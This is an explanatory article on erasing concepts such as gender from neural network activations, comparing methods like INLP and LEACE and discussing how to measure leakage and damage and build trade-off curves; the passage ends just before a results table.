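# Removing a concept from neural network activations: the trade-off with preserved information, and how it changes with layer depth

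## What it means to remove a concept from activations

Concept erasure techniques edit the internal vectors of a neural network so that a chosen attribute of the input, such as the gender of the person a text describes, no longer shows up in them. An ideal edit would leave everything else in the vectors unchanged. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) traces work on the problem back to fair classification. Researchers now also use the same techniques to study how networks work. Each vector carries many overlapping attributes, so an edit that removes gender can easily remove some information about profession too.

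### Activations, directions and probes

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers and outputs another, called an activation. A language model has one activation per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) edited models whose activations had between 768 and 5,376 entries.

Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to the vector it received. If x is the vector before the layer and f(x) is what the layer computes, the vector afterwards is x + f(x). This running total is called the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so the stream carries information forward, and an edit at one layer changes the input of every layer after it. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that layers write features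 into small subspaces of the stream, each spanned by only a few directions, and that later layers read the features from those subspaces. These subspaces work as communication channels in the sense of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

The simplest account treats a concept as a direction in activation space. For gender, this is a vector u whose dot product with the activation x tends to be high when the text is about a woman and low when it is about a man. Erasing gender then means making u·x uninformative about gender. This account may be too simple. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Directions to Regions* that searching for single global directions overlooks concepts with a nonlinear or many-dimensional structure. They model the activations of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, as a collection of regions,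 each with its own centre and local directions of variation. Most of the mathematics of erasure still relies on directions because they allow proofs.

Researchers test whether an activation carries a concept by training a classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from the activation. A linear probe computes a weighted sum w·x + b of the activation x and picks a class based on the result, while a nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network. High accuracy on texts not used in training shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

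### Gender and profession in biographies

Much of this literature uses the dataset from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which contains 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The biographies cover 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). The researchers took a binary gender label from the pronouns in each biography, and they acknowledge that this is a simplification. The task is to predict the occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which states the occupation.

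Their classifiers did worse on the less common gender in an occupation. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. A simple classifier based only on which words occur labelled 71% of the male surgeons correctly but 54.5% of the female ones. Women were therefore 11.6% of the surgeons it identified correctly, so a recruiter who relied on it would have made the imbalance worse.

When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles from the texts, the gaps between men and women shrank but did not close. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, a neural network still predicted gender from the stripped texts with 68.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Words such as "husband" and "women" still revealed gender, and too many other words correlate with it to delete them all.

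So the edit has to be made to the activations instead of the text. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) passed the biographies through BERT, an early transformer language model. For each biography, they kept one vector, the last-layer activation of a marker token that stands for the whole text. A linear classifier then predicted the profession from that vector. Here gender is the target concept, which the edit should remove, and profession is a control concept, which the edit should leave intact. An eraser is a function that maps each activation to an edited activation with less information about the target concept.

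### Linear guardedness

Ravfogel and colleagues consider a concept such as gender removed if no linear classifier can predict it more accurately than a rule that always guesses the most common class. They call this linear guarding. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly different definition that is easier to reason about. Activations linearly guard a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear probe achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and it is convex if the penalty for the average of several predictions never exceeds the average of their penalties. The cross-entropy loss used in logistic regression is convex.

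For a class label such as gender, Belrose and colleagues prove that this state holds exactly when the classes have the same mean activation. A linear probe's average output over all women's biographies equals its output at the mean of the women's activations. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on women is at least its loss at that mean, and the same holds for men. If the two means are equal, the probe therefore can do no better than one that gives every biography the same output. If the means differ, adding a small linear term along the difference to the best constant prediction lowers the cross-entropy loss. Having equal means is also equivalent to having zero covariance between the label and every entry of the activation.

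That replaces a question about all possible linear probes with a check on averages, but the guarantee has limits. Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the two definitions are not equivalent. Suppose an activation has a single entry, with values 1, 1, 1 and −3 for four women and −1, −1, −1 and 3 for four men. Both means are zero and logistic regression cannot improve on a constant, yet the rule "positive means woman" is right in six cases of eight. Equal means also do not limit nonlinear probes, and He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equality on the data used to fit an eraser may not hold on new data. Equality over a whole dataset also does not imply equality within a part of it, so gender may be guarded across all biographies and still be predictable among the nurses.

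### INLP: train a classifier, remove its direction, repeat

Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), the method that Ravfogel and colleagues proposed, works as follows for a concept with two classes.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the activations. Its weights form a vector w, scaled here to length one.
2. Replace every activation x by x − (w·x)w. This deletes the component of x along w and leaves all perpendicular components alone. The classifier from the first step now gives every biography the same output.
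3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations, and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing the majority class.

The directions found in successive rounds are perpendicular, so the rounds combine into a single projection matrix, which needs no gender labels when applied to new biographies. Each round removes at most one dimension from the activations. For the BERT biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers, each on the biographies of one randomly chosen profession, because guardedness over all biographies does not imply guardedness within a profession. They then retrained the final layer, which predicts the profession, on the edited vectors.

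The theorem about means suggests why removing one concept takes so many rounds. Let δ be the difference between the mean activation for women and the mean for men. Removing w turns this difference into δ − (w·δ)w, which is zero only if w points along δ. The direction learned by a classifier generally differs from δ, because it also depends on how the activations spread around their means. Some of the difference therefore remains, and the next classifier detects it.

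Mean projection instead removes δ itself, which makes the two means equal in a single step. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) tested it on gender in word vectors in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. One projection gave linear guarding comparable to that of 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

### LEACE: the smallest change that equalises the means

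Mean projection reaches linear guardedness in one step, but it is not the gentlest way there. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the solution to an explicit problem: among all affine functions of the activation, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant, find the one that gives linear guardedness with the smallest mean squared distance between the original and the edited activations. Belrose and colleagues derive the answer in closed form:

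r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

In this formula, x is an activation, r(x) is the edited activation, and E[x] is the mean over all activations. W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix Σ (a pseudoinverse if some directions have no variance). Multiplying by W rescales the data so that the variance is the same in every direction and no two directions correlate. W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which undoes the rescaling. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions spanned by W times the covariance between the activation's entries and the concept label.

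The formula, read from right to left, centres the activation, whitens it, keeps only the part that correlates with gender, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it from x. Erasing a concept with k classes requires removing at most k − 1 directions, because the covariances with the k class labels add up to zero, so a two-class concept needs only one. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions with LEACE, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the tags partly predictable.

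For two classes and an invertible covariance matrix, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [δ·Σ⁻¹(x − E[x]) / δ·Σ⁻¹δ] δ

LEACE and mean projection both move every activation along δ, the line between the two class means, but by different amounts. Mean projection removes the whole component along δ, while LEACE keeps the part that other entries of the activation can account for, which it calculates from the correlations in Σ.

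An example with two entries shows the difference. The first entry is 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses. The second is the first entry plus 1 for women, or the first entry minus 1 for men. The four combinations of occupation and gender are equally common. The numbers come from Belrose and colleagues, and the occupation and gender labels are added here.

| Biography | Activation | After mean projection | After LEACE |
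|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon, woman | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Surgeon, man | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Nurse, woman | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Nurse, man | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The class means are (0, 1) for women and (0, −1) for men, so only the second entry correlates with gender. Mean projection removes everything along the line between the two means, which here sets that entry to zero. LEACE replaces the entry with the value predicted from profession alone. Both methods remove gender, but the mean squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE. The difference could matter a good deal in a real network, because a later layer may get profession from the second entry.

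The distance an activation moves is only a proxy for how much useful information it loses. LEACE is fitted with gender labels but no profession labels, so it cannot prioritise preserving the parts of the activation that matter for profession over parts that are irrelevant. The example is also easier for both methods than the actual biographies, because its surgeons are equally likely to be women or men, while in the biographies gender and profession are correlated.

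### Erasing, steering and editing weights

Steering is easy to confuse with erasure. It pushes activations toward or away from a concept to change what the model does, for instance by adding a fixed vector to each of them. Adding the same vector v to every activation shifts the mean for women and the mean for men by v, so the difference between them stays the same. A newly trained linear probe would recover gender exactly as well as before, even if the model's output had changed completely. Erasure instead aims to make the activations of the two groups hard to tell apart, without favouring either group.

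Weight editing changes the network's parameters instead of the vectors that pass through it. Akbari and colleagues distinguish post-hoc erasers, which modify activations and leave the model unchanged, from methods that fine-tune the model until it stops encoding the concept. Editing the activation is equivalent to editing the weights when the eraser is a projection matrix and a single linear layer takes the edited activation as its input. Ravfogel and colleagues note that applying a classifier's weights to a projected activation gives the same result as multiplying the projection into the weights and applying them to the original activation. In the biography task, one can therefore describe the same INLP edit either as erasing gender from the vector or as making the profession classifier insensitive to certain directions.

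### Why people erase concepts, and what gets in the way

Fairness is the older motive. If the activations linearly guard gender, any linear classifier applied to them gives men and women the same average score. This is a real but narrow constraint on an automated decision, since it does not ensure that the classifier recognises female surgeons as reliably as male ones. Privacy is a related motive. He and colleagues consider hospitals that share activations computed from chest radiographs, which should support a diagnosis without revealing whether the patient has a chest tube.

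The other main use is to test whether a model relies on a concept. A probe can show that BERT's activations contain syntactic information, but only an intervention can show that BERT needs it to predict words. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, erases the concept and measures how much worse the model becomes at its task. A drop in performance is evidence that the model relies on the concept only if the edit removed little else. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, used INLP to erase grammatical dependency labels, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 9%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 5%, so the first drop couldn't be attributed to the loss of syntax. With mean projection, erasing the labels lowered accuracy to 79% while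 the random control stayed at 94%, so that drop could count as evidence that BERT relies on syntax.

Both uses call for an edit that meets two goals. It should minimize leakage, which is the information about the target concept that a probe can still recover, and damage, which is the loss of other information in the activation. Either goal is trivial alone. An eraser that changes nothing does no damage, and one that replaces every activation with the overall mean has no leakage but destroys all the other information too. The goals conflict because concepts are often entangled, as Avitan and colleagues put it. For example, the parts of an activation that carry gender overlap with the parts that carry profession. They add that the other concepts at risk are usually unknown, which makes it hard to design an eraser with an explicit constraint to preserve them.

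Many other erasers lie between the two trivial ones. If one leaves less leakage than another and does no more damage, it is the better choice. The Pareto frontier is the set of erasers for which no available alternative is at least as good on both leakage and damage and better on one. Along the frontier, reducing leakage always increases damage.

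## How to measure what was removed and what was damaged

Comparing two erasers requires a measure of leakage and a measure of damage. There are several measures of each, and the choice can determine whether an eraser looks nearly perfect or nearly useless. He et al. used LEACE to try to remove attributes such as smiling or wearing earrings from the activations of four image models on photographs of celebrities. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random photograph with the attribute than to a random one without it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. A linear probe tested on the photographs used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5. On new photographs, linear probes scored about 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the image model, and small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

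### Measures of leakage

Most studies train a probe on the edited activations and subtract a chance baseline from its accuracy. Avitan and colleagues, for example, use a nonlinear probe, and their baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

The result depends on the kind of probe. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) tested the same edited activations with a neural network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a vector by looking at the most similar training vectors. On the biographies, the probes recovered gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, against a floor of 53.7%. On Dial-Mention, a dataset of tweets with a floor of 50.1%, the neural network reached 52.9%, the support vector machine 56.0% and the nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%, so the measured leakage of a single edit ranged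 from 2.8 to 7.2 points. On the related dataset Dial-Sentiment, the neural network scored highest. Trying several kinds of probe and reporting the highest accuracy is therefore safer.

Akbari and colleagues also measure the probe's accuracy on its own training data, because low accuracy on new data may only mean that the probe had too few training examples. If a flexible probe cannot fit its training examples, the activations of the two groups probably overlap. As their eraser ran, the training accuracy of a probe with five hidden layers fell to nearly chance.

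Accuracy does not reflect how hard the concept was to find. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore measure description length, the number of bits it takes to send the concept labels to someone who already has the activations. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes a way to compute it, called online coding. The probe predicts the label of one text at a time. Each prediction adds

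−log₂ p(yₜ | xₜ, θₜ₋₁)

bits to the total, where xₜ is the activation, yₜ is the true label and θₜ₋₁ are the probe's parameters before it has seen that label. The probe then learns from the label and moves on to the next text.

If half of n people are women, encoding their gender labels without the activations takes n bits. A shorter code with the activations is a sign of leakage. Suppose two probes both reach 80% accuracy, one after 500 biographies and the other after 50,000. Measured by accuracy, their leakage is the same, but the first probe produces a much shorter code. A probe that learns very late can even end above chance without shortening the code, because its early mistakes add more bits than its later predictions save.

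The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how strongly similarity in activations goes together with similarity in labels. It uses one similarity function, or kernel, for activations and another for labels, and doesn't need a probe. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Researchers can't compute it exactly from a sample of vectors with thousands of entries, but they can get a lower bound by subtracting a probe's cross-entropy loss from the uncertainty in the labels. An estimate of zero may then only mean that the probe was weak.

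The measures can give conflicting results even in a simple case. Suppose each person's activation is a single number. Half of the people are men, whose activation is 0, and half are women, whose activation is 1 or −1 with equal probability.

| Measure | Value in this example | What a value of zero rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe's improvement in cross-entropy over a constant guess | 0 | A better linear probe under this loss, on the same data |
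| Nonlinear probe's accuracy above the floor | 50 points | More accurate guessing by this kind of probe with this much training data |
| Saving in description length | Almost 1 bit per person | Patterns that the probe learns early enough to make up for its first mistakes |
| HSIC with linear kernels | 0 | A difference between the mean activations |
| HSIC with Gaussian kernels | Above 0 | Any statistical dependence |
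| Mutual information | 1 bit | Any statistical dependence |

For HSIC and mutual information, the last column refers to the true distribution. An estimate from a finite sample can be close to zero even when some dependence remains.

### Why the probe must be retrained after the edit

A probe trained before the edit can fall to chance accuracy afterward even if the concept is still present, so reusing it can be badly misleading. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) demonstrates this in small networks of several types, trained on tasks that require keeping track of a value across a sequence. In the Dyck task, a network reads a string of brackets and outputs how deeply nested the current position is. In the Parity task, it outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd. Jiang trained a linear probe to predict the answer from a layer's activations, projected the probe's direction out of them, and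 trained a new probe on the edited activations.

The new probe did as well as the old one. For Dyck in the first layer of a transformer, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the edit. For Parity in the last layer of Mamba, a network that updates a running state instead of using attention, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. Jiang tested 15 combinations of task and network with four training runs each, and accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value in 58 of the 60 runs.

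Jiang explains this with an activation that contains the same label twice, h = (y, y). A probe may use only the first entry. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe then fails completely, which would suggest zero leakage, but a new probe can still recover y perfectly from the second entry.

Without retraining the probe, it is also easy to misinterpret the effect on the network. On Dyck, the transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy when the probe's direction was removed, although the information was still there. On Parity and a third task, which involves combining permutations, removing one direction reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%, suggesting that they did not rely on the information. Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 directions, retraining the probe each time. In nine of the ten combinations of network and task, the networks lost 78%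 to 98% of their accuracy above chance, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. The networks had relied on the information, and removing a single direction had not erased it.

### Measures of damage

The most direct measure of damage is how far the activations have moved, measured by the mean squared distance between the original and edited vectors, which LEACE minimises, or by their cosine similarity. Researchers can also train probes for control concepts such as profession and compare the probes' accuracy before and after the edit. Another option is to pass the edited activations through the rest of the network and measure the change in its accuracy or loss, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new word probabilities, which is zero if the probabilities are the same.

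Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report several of these measures for the same edits. They used mean projection to remove 12 part-of-speech categories, such as noun and verb, from BERT's activations, then had BERT predict hidden words. INLP removed 240 directions to erase the same categories, so they also removed 240 random directions as its baseline.

| Edit | Cosine similarity to original | Word prediction accuracy | KL divergence |
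|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 57.0% | 0 |
| Mean projection, 12 directions | 0.88 | 48.6% | 0.86 |
| 240 random directions | 0.83 | 54.3% | 0.49 |

The random edit changed the activations more but harmed BERT's predictions less. Jiang found a similar mismatch when comparing the probe's direction with random directions along which the activations vary about as much. Removing one of these random directions never eliminated more than 0.4% of the accuracy above chance, while removing the probe's direction eliminated nearly a third of it in the Dyck transformer. The network depends on some directions far more than on others, so how far an edit moves the activations is a poor substitute for the other measures.

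Output measures combine the intended loss of the target concept with any other damage. Some of the 8.4 points that BERT lost under mean projection, for example, may come from the loss of part-of-speech information, which the edit was meant to remove. To separate the two, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues add the true labels back to the edited activations. If the edit removed only the target concept, accuracy should recover. In an experiment on grammatical dependency labels, where BERT's input included the word it had to predict, accuracy with the labels added back was 96.8% for mean projection but only 87.1% for INLP, so INLP had apparently removed other information that BERT uses for prediction.

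Control accuracy avoids this mixing, but it only covers the concepts that researchers chose to test. If an eraser for gender leaves profession accuracy unchanged, it may still have removed a person's nationality or the tone of the text. Word prediction depends on many kinds of information, so measuring it can reveal damage that researchers didn't think to look for. But it only covers information that the model uses on the test texts, and if the edit is in a middle layer, later layers may amplify or dampen the damage before it reaches the output.

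### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, combine removal and preservation into a single score. They use probes that output a probability for each value of a concept. For an edit that removes a concept with k possible values, they define

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) · d(P′, U)

selectivity = 1 − d(Q′, Q)/m

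reliability = 2 · completeness · selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Here P′ contains the probe's probabilities for the target concept after the edit, and U gives every value the same probability. Q and Q′ contain the probabilities for a control concept before and after the edit. The total variation distance d is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and m is the largest possible distance from Q. Canby and colleagues average completeness and selectivity over all test examples, and reliability is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

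Suppose an edit does nothing, and the probe gives a sentence probabilities of (1, 0) for a singular or plural subject. The distance from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 2 · 0.5 = 0. The probabilities for the control concept have not changed, so selectivity is 1. Reliability is 2 · 0 · 1 / (0 + 1) = 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Reliability is zero only because the probe gives the singular a probability of 1. With probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), completeness would be 0.2 and reliability 0.33.

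Canby and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in BERT. In a sentence such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", they hid the verb and edited BERT's activation at that position. The target concept was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the control concept was the same property of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). They trained the evaluation probes on separate sentences, selected so that the two properties were statistically independent. Otherwise, a probe for one noun's number could have relied partly on the other's.

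With all methods, stronger edits were more complete but less selective. At its most reliable setting in the last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33, a selectivity of 0.78 and a reliability of 0.46. RLACE, which looks for a small set of directions whose removal defeats the best linear probe, had a reliability of 0.43. The other methods tried to reverse the subject's number rather than remove it. AlterRep, which pushes activations to the other side of the boundaries learned by INLP's classifiers, had a completeness of 1.00, a selectivity of 0.72 and a reliability of 0.83. Three nonlinear methods, which change the activation until a neural network predicts the opposite number, had reliabilities between 0.51 and 0.55. They were the most reliable methods in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. INLP and RLACE were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

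AlterRep reverses a concept, so its completeness score measures whether the probe now predicts the opposite value. If an edit swaps every singular and plural, a retrained probe can recover the original grammatical number perfectly by learning the reversed rule. These results therefore do not mean that AlterRep is the better eraser.

The low completeness of INLP and RLACE is also hard to interpret, because Canby and colleagues never retrain their probes on edited activations. A completeness of 0.33 means that the probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average, but that value may have been wrong. If an eraser replaced every activation with the same vector, no information would remain, yet a probe that wasn't trained on this vector might give "singular" a probability of 90%, for a completeness of 0.2. Canby and colleagues suggest that the removal methods may score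 low because they produce vectors unlike those the probes were trained on.

They leave the probes unchanged because they want to know what an existing model does with its activations, and that model is not retrained after the edit either. This is reasonable if the probe and the model use the same parts of the activation. But if a label is stored twice, as in Jiang's example, the probe could depend on the deleted copy and the model on the intact one. The case for retraining is clearer for fairness or privacy, because anyone who receives the edited activations can train a new classifier on them.

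### Leakage that comes from the task itself

Even with a retrained probe, a good eraser can score badly if the target concept is correlated with information that should remain. Most nurses in the biographies are women, so a probe that can identify nurses can predict gender fairly well, and it can still do so after any erasure that preserves profession.

He and colleagues separate such permitted guesses from conditional leakage, their term for information about the target concept beyond what the task label reveals. Their main example uses 19,237 chest radiographs. The task is to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the target concept is whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Of the images with a tube, 88.1% show a collapsed lung, compared with 10.9% of those without. Someone who knew only the diagnosis could therefore predict tubes with an AUROC of 1/2 + (0.881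 − 0.109)/2 = 0.886.

To measure conditional leakage, He and colleagues give the probe the diagnosis as well as the edited activation. They then compute the AUROC separately for images with and without a collapsed lung and take a weighted average. Within each group, every patient has the same diagnosis, so the diagnosis cannot help tell patients apart, and any score above 0.5 has to come from the activation.

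One study compared LEACE with TC-LEACE, a variant that equalises the mean activations for patients with and without a tube within each diagnosis group instead of across the whole dataset.

| Activations | AUROC for tube, all images | AUROC for tube, same diagnosis | Linear probe's AUROC for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.934 | 0.870 | 0.907 |
| LEACE | 0.804 | 0.771 | 0.731 |
| TC-LEACE | 0.857 | 0.767 | 0.865 |

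TC-LEACE leaks more than LEACE when leakage is measured across all images, but the two leak almost equally among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE also preserves the diagnosis much better, and the ordinary leakage measure penalizes it for doing so.

The ordinary measure can also miss real leakage. After LEACE, the AUROC over all images was 0.804, which is lower than the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone. But the AUROC within the diagnosis groups was 0.771, so the activations still contained information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides. Such leakage is possible even when the edited activation is completely independent of the tube. Suppose the diagnosis and the tube are two independent fair coin flips, and the edited activation records only whether they match. The tube cannot be predicted from the activation alone better than by chance, but it can be determined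 exactly from the activation and the diagnosis together. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also reports leakage within the classes of the task, measured with a separate linear probe for each class, after edits that left little leakage over the whole dataset.

The overstatement is larger when the two concepts are more strongly correlated. Across 85 pairs of attributes in the celebrity photographs, most of them weakly correlated, the ordinary AUROC after LEACE exceeded the conditional one by only about 0.003 on average. Among the most strongly correlated third of the pairs, the gap was 0.008 to 0.010. The radiograph result comes from a single pair of concepts, and each test set contained only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung.

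### What a study has to report

Researchers need to report which kind of probe they used to measure damage as well as leakage, because the measured damage can depend on the probe. On the radiographs, LEACE lowered the AUROC for the diagnosis by 0.176 with a linear probe but by only 0.021 with a neural network. Researchers also need to list their control concepts and report how strongly these correlate with the target concept. Otherwise, readers can't tell how much of the leakage the task permits.

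The choice of chance baseline can change the result just as much. After Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased 41 dependency labels from BERT with mean projection, a probe still predicted the correct label 14.3% of the time. That is 12 points better than choosing among the labels at random, but only 3 points better than always guessing the most common label. For rare concepts, accuracy may not be informative. Only 7.4% of the radiographs show a chest tube, so a classifier that never predicts one is right 92.6% of the time. A probe can rank patients well without improving on that accuracy, and AUROC avoids this problem by measuring the ranking.

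Leakage and damage should be measured on data that was not used to fit the eraser or train the probes. He and colleagues fitted the eraser on one group of patients, trained the leakage probes on another and tested them on a third. After erasure, the class means still differ slightly on new data, especially when the activations have many dimensions and the fitting sample is small. Testing on the fitting data would have hidden this difference.

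Finally, the damage should be compared with the damage from random edits of the same size. Jiang removed 100 probe directions from the Dyck transformer's 128-dimensional activations, and the network lost 93% of its accuracy above chance. Removing 100 random directions caused a 59% loss, so the 93% loss alone is not strong evidence that the network used the removed concept. The difference was much clearer with 32 directions, where removing the probe's directions caused an 83% loss and removing random ones caused a 4% loss.

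## How to construct the trade-off curve

One eraser gives a single pair of numbers, its damage and its leakage. Drawing a curve requires a series of edits to the same activations, from weak to strong, all scored the same way.

1. Choose the layer, the target and control concepts, and the measures of leakage and damage. Split the data into parts for fitting erasers, training probes, validation and testing.
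2. Fit a family of erasers that remove different amounts. Include the unedited activations, which have zero damage and the full original leakage.
3. Apply each eraser and train new probes on the edited activations, for the control concepts as well as the target.
4. Score every edit on the validation data. Discard any edit that another one dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on both measures and better on one.
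5. If the application needs a single edit, choose it from those that remain, still using only the validation data.
6. Measure the remaining edits on the test data. Repeat the procedure with several random seeds and report intervals.

Each curve uses a single layer because leakage before the edit differs between layers, so mixing them would confuse the effect of the layer with the effect of the edit. Intervals over seeds reflect the randomness in training erasers and probes, but not in which texts end up in the test set, unless each seed also draws a new split. It therefore helps to resample the test examples as well.

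### Four ways to generate a family of edits

The simplest control is edit strength. If T(x) is the fully edited version of an activation x, an edit of strength λ produces

(1 − λ)x + λT(x)

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of interpolation for steering. A small classifier sets the strength for each token, so tokens with no sign of toxic language stay almost unchanged.

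Interpolating between the original activation x and the fully edited activation T(x) works badly for erasure. Suppose T deletes the component of x along a unit vector u. At strength λ, the interpolated activation x′ satisfies u·x′ = (1 − λ)(u·x). At λ = 0.9, a tenth of the component remains, and a new probe can compensate by multiplying its weight on that component by ten. More generally, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) prove in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* that if an affine edit is invertible, every linear probe on the original activations has a linear probe on the edited ones that gives the same output. They also tested a filter that shrinks directions without deleting them. Probe accuracy was 0.893 both before and after, but this was an easy case because the filter barely changed the activations.

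In principle, a partial edit (λ < 1) leaves leakage at its original level, although a regularised probe or a small training set may make leakage appear to fall. The edit can still reduce the network's accuracy, because the rest of the network cannot adjust its weights to the altered activations. If damage is measured by this loss of accuracy, a partial edit can be worse than no edit, since it does damage without reducing leakage.

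The second control is the number of removed directions. INLP removes one more direction in each round. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduced LEOPARD, an eraser that lets the user set the number of directions to keep. For each setting, LEOPARD learns a new projection that makes the activation distributions of the different classes, such as women and men, as similar as possible.

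Iterative erasers have a third control, the number of rounds. Saving the activations after each round gives a curve from a single run. But each round builds on the previous one, so a later edit may remove less of the concept than an edit optimised from scratch for the same damage.

The fourth is the weight in a combined loss. Researchers train an eraser to minimise a leakage term plus μ times a damage term, then train another with a different μ. Akbari and colleagues' eraser, Obliviator, minimises a loss of this type. It takes the HSIC between the edited activation and the target concept, and subtracts weighted HSIC terms for the information to keep: the original activation, the activation from the previous round and, if labels are available, the control concept. Without a damage term, nothing in the loss limits the edit. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues learned the steering edit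 and its strengths together, the strengths were close to 1 for all tokens until they added a penalty for changing the activations of neutral inputs.

### Choosing an edit with a budget or a weighted sum

The six edits below are hypothetical. Damage and leakage are in percentage points, and lower is better for both. The last two columns give the settings at which each of two selection rules would choose the edit.

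| Edit | Damage | Leakage | Damage budget | Weight w on leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | Below 1 | Below 1/8 |
| B | 1 | 12 | 1 to just under 3 | 1/8 to 1/4 |
| C | 2 | 13 | Never | Never |
| D | 3 | 4 | 3 to just under 6 | 1/4 to 5/4 |
| E | 6 | 3 | 6 to just under 8 | Never |
| F | 8 | 0 | 8 or more | Above 5/4 |

B dominates C because it has less damage and less leakage. No edit dominates any of the other five, so A, B, D, E and F form the Pareto frontier of this family.

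A damage budget fixes the most damage that is acceptable and takes the edit with the least leakage within that limit. Budgets of 1, 3, 5 and 10 points select B, D, D and F. A weighted sum instead gives each edit the score

damage + w · leakage

and takes the lowest, where w is the number of points of damage that a one-point reduction in leakage is worth.

E is not the best choice at any weight w, because it would have to beat both D and F. It beats D only when 6 + 3w < 3 + 4w, which requires w > 3, and it beats F only when 6 + 3w < 8, which requires w < 2/3.

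In the plot of leakage against damage, edits with the same score lie on a straight line. Finding the lowest score amounts to sliding this line toward the origin until it reaches the last edit. At a damage of 6, the straight line from D to F has a leakage of 1.6, while E has a leakage of 3. Because E lies above the line from D to F, the sliding line passes E before it reaches at least one of D and F, whatever its slope. Weighted sums can therefore only find edits on parts of the frontier that curve toward the origin.

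Most applications need one fixed edit, and for these E is a reasonable choice for anyone who can accept 6 points of damage but not 8. Someone who can use more than one edit could ignore E. They could apply D to a random 40% of the texts and F to the rest, and record which edit each text received. For ideal probes, this mixture dominates E, with an average damage of 6 and an average leakage of 1.6.

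The blind spot matters for erasers trained with a combined loss, since they minimise a weighted sum. With perfect optimisation, no value of μ would produce E, and the plot would have an unexplained gap between D and F. A weight chosen for leakage in accuracy points also means something different for leakage in bits, whereas a damage budget depends only on the units of damage.

With a budget, however, small measurement errors can abruptly change the choice. D only just fits a budget of 3 points. If its measured damage were 3.1, the choice would switch to B, and leakage would rise from 4 to 12. Publishing the whole curve lets readers see how close the choice was.

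Researchers can also set a limit on leakage and minimise damage within it. For LEOPARD, Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest limiting how well a probe may recover the target concept, then keeping as many directions as that limit allows. In the invented example, a leakage limit of 3 points selects E.

### Sweeping the number of directions

Saillenfest and Lemberger used LEOPARD to erase gender from 768-dimensional BERT activations of the biographies. They tested a standard version, which learns the projection directly, and a cascaded version, which first removes the linear gender signal with a form of LEACE. All accuracies are averages over five runs with nonlinear probes. In the table, leakage is gender accuracy minus 53.5%, the accuracy of guessing, and damage is the drop in profession accuracy from the original 80.0%.

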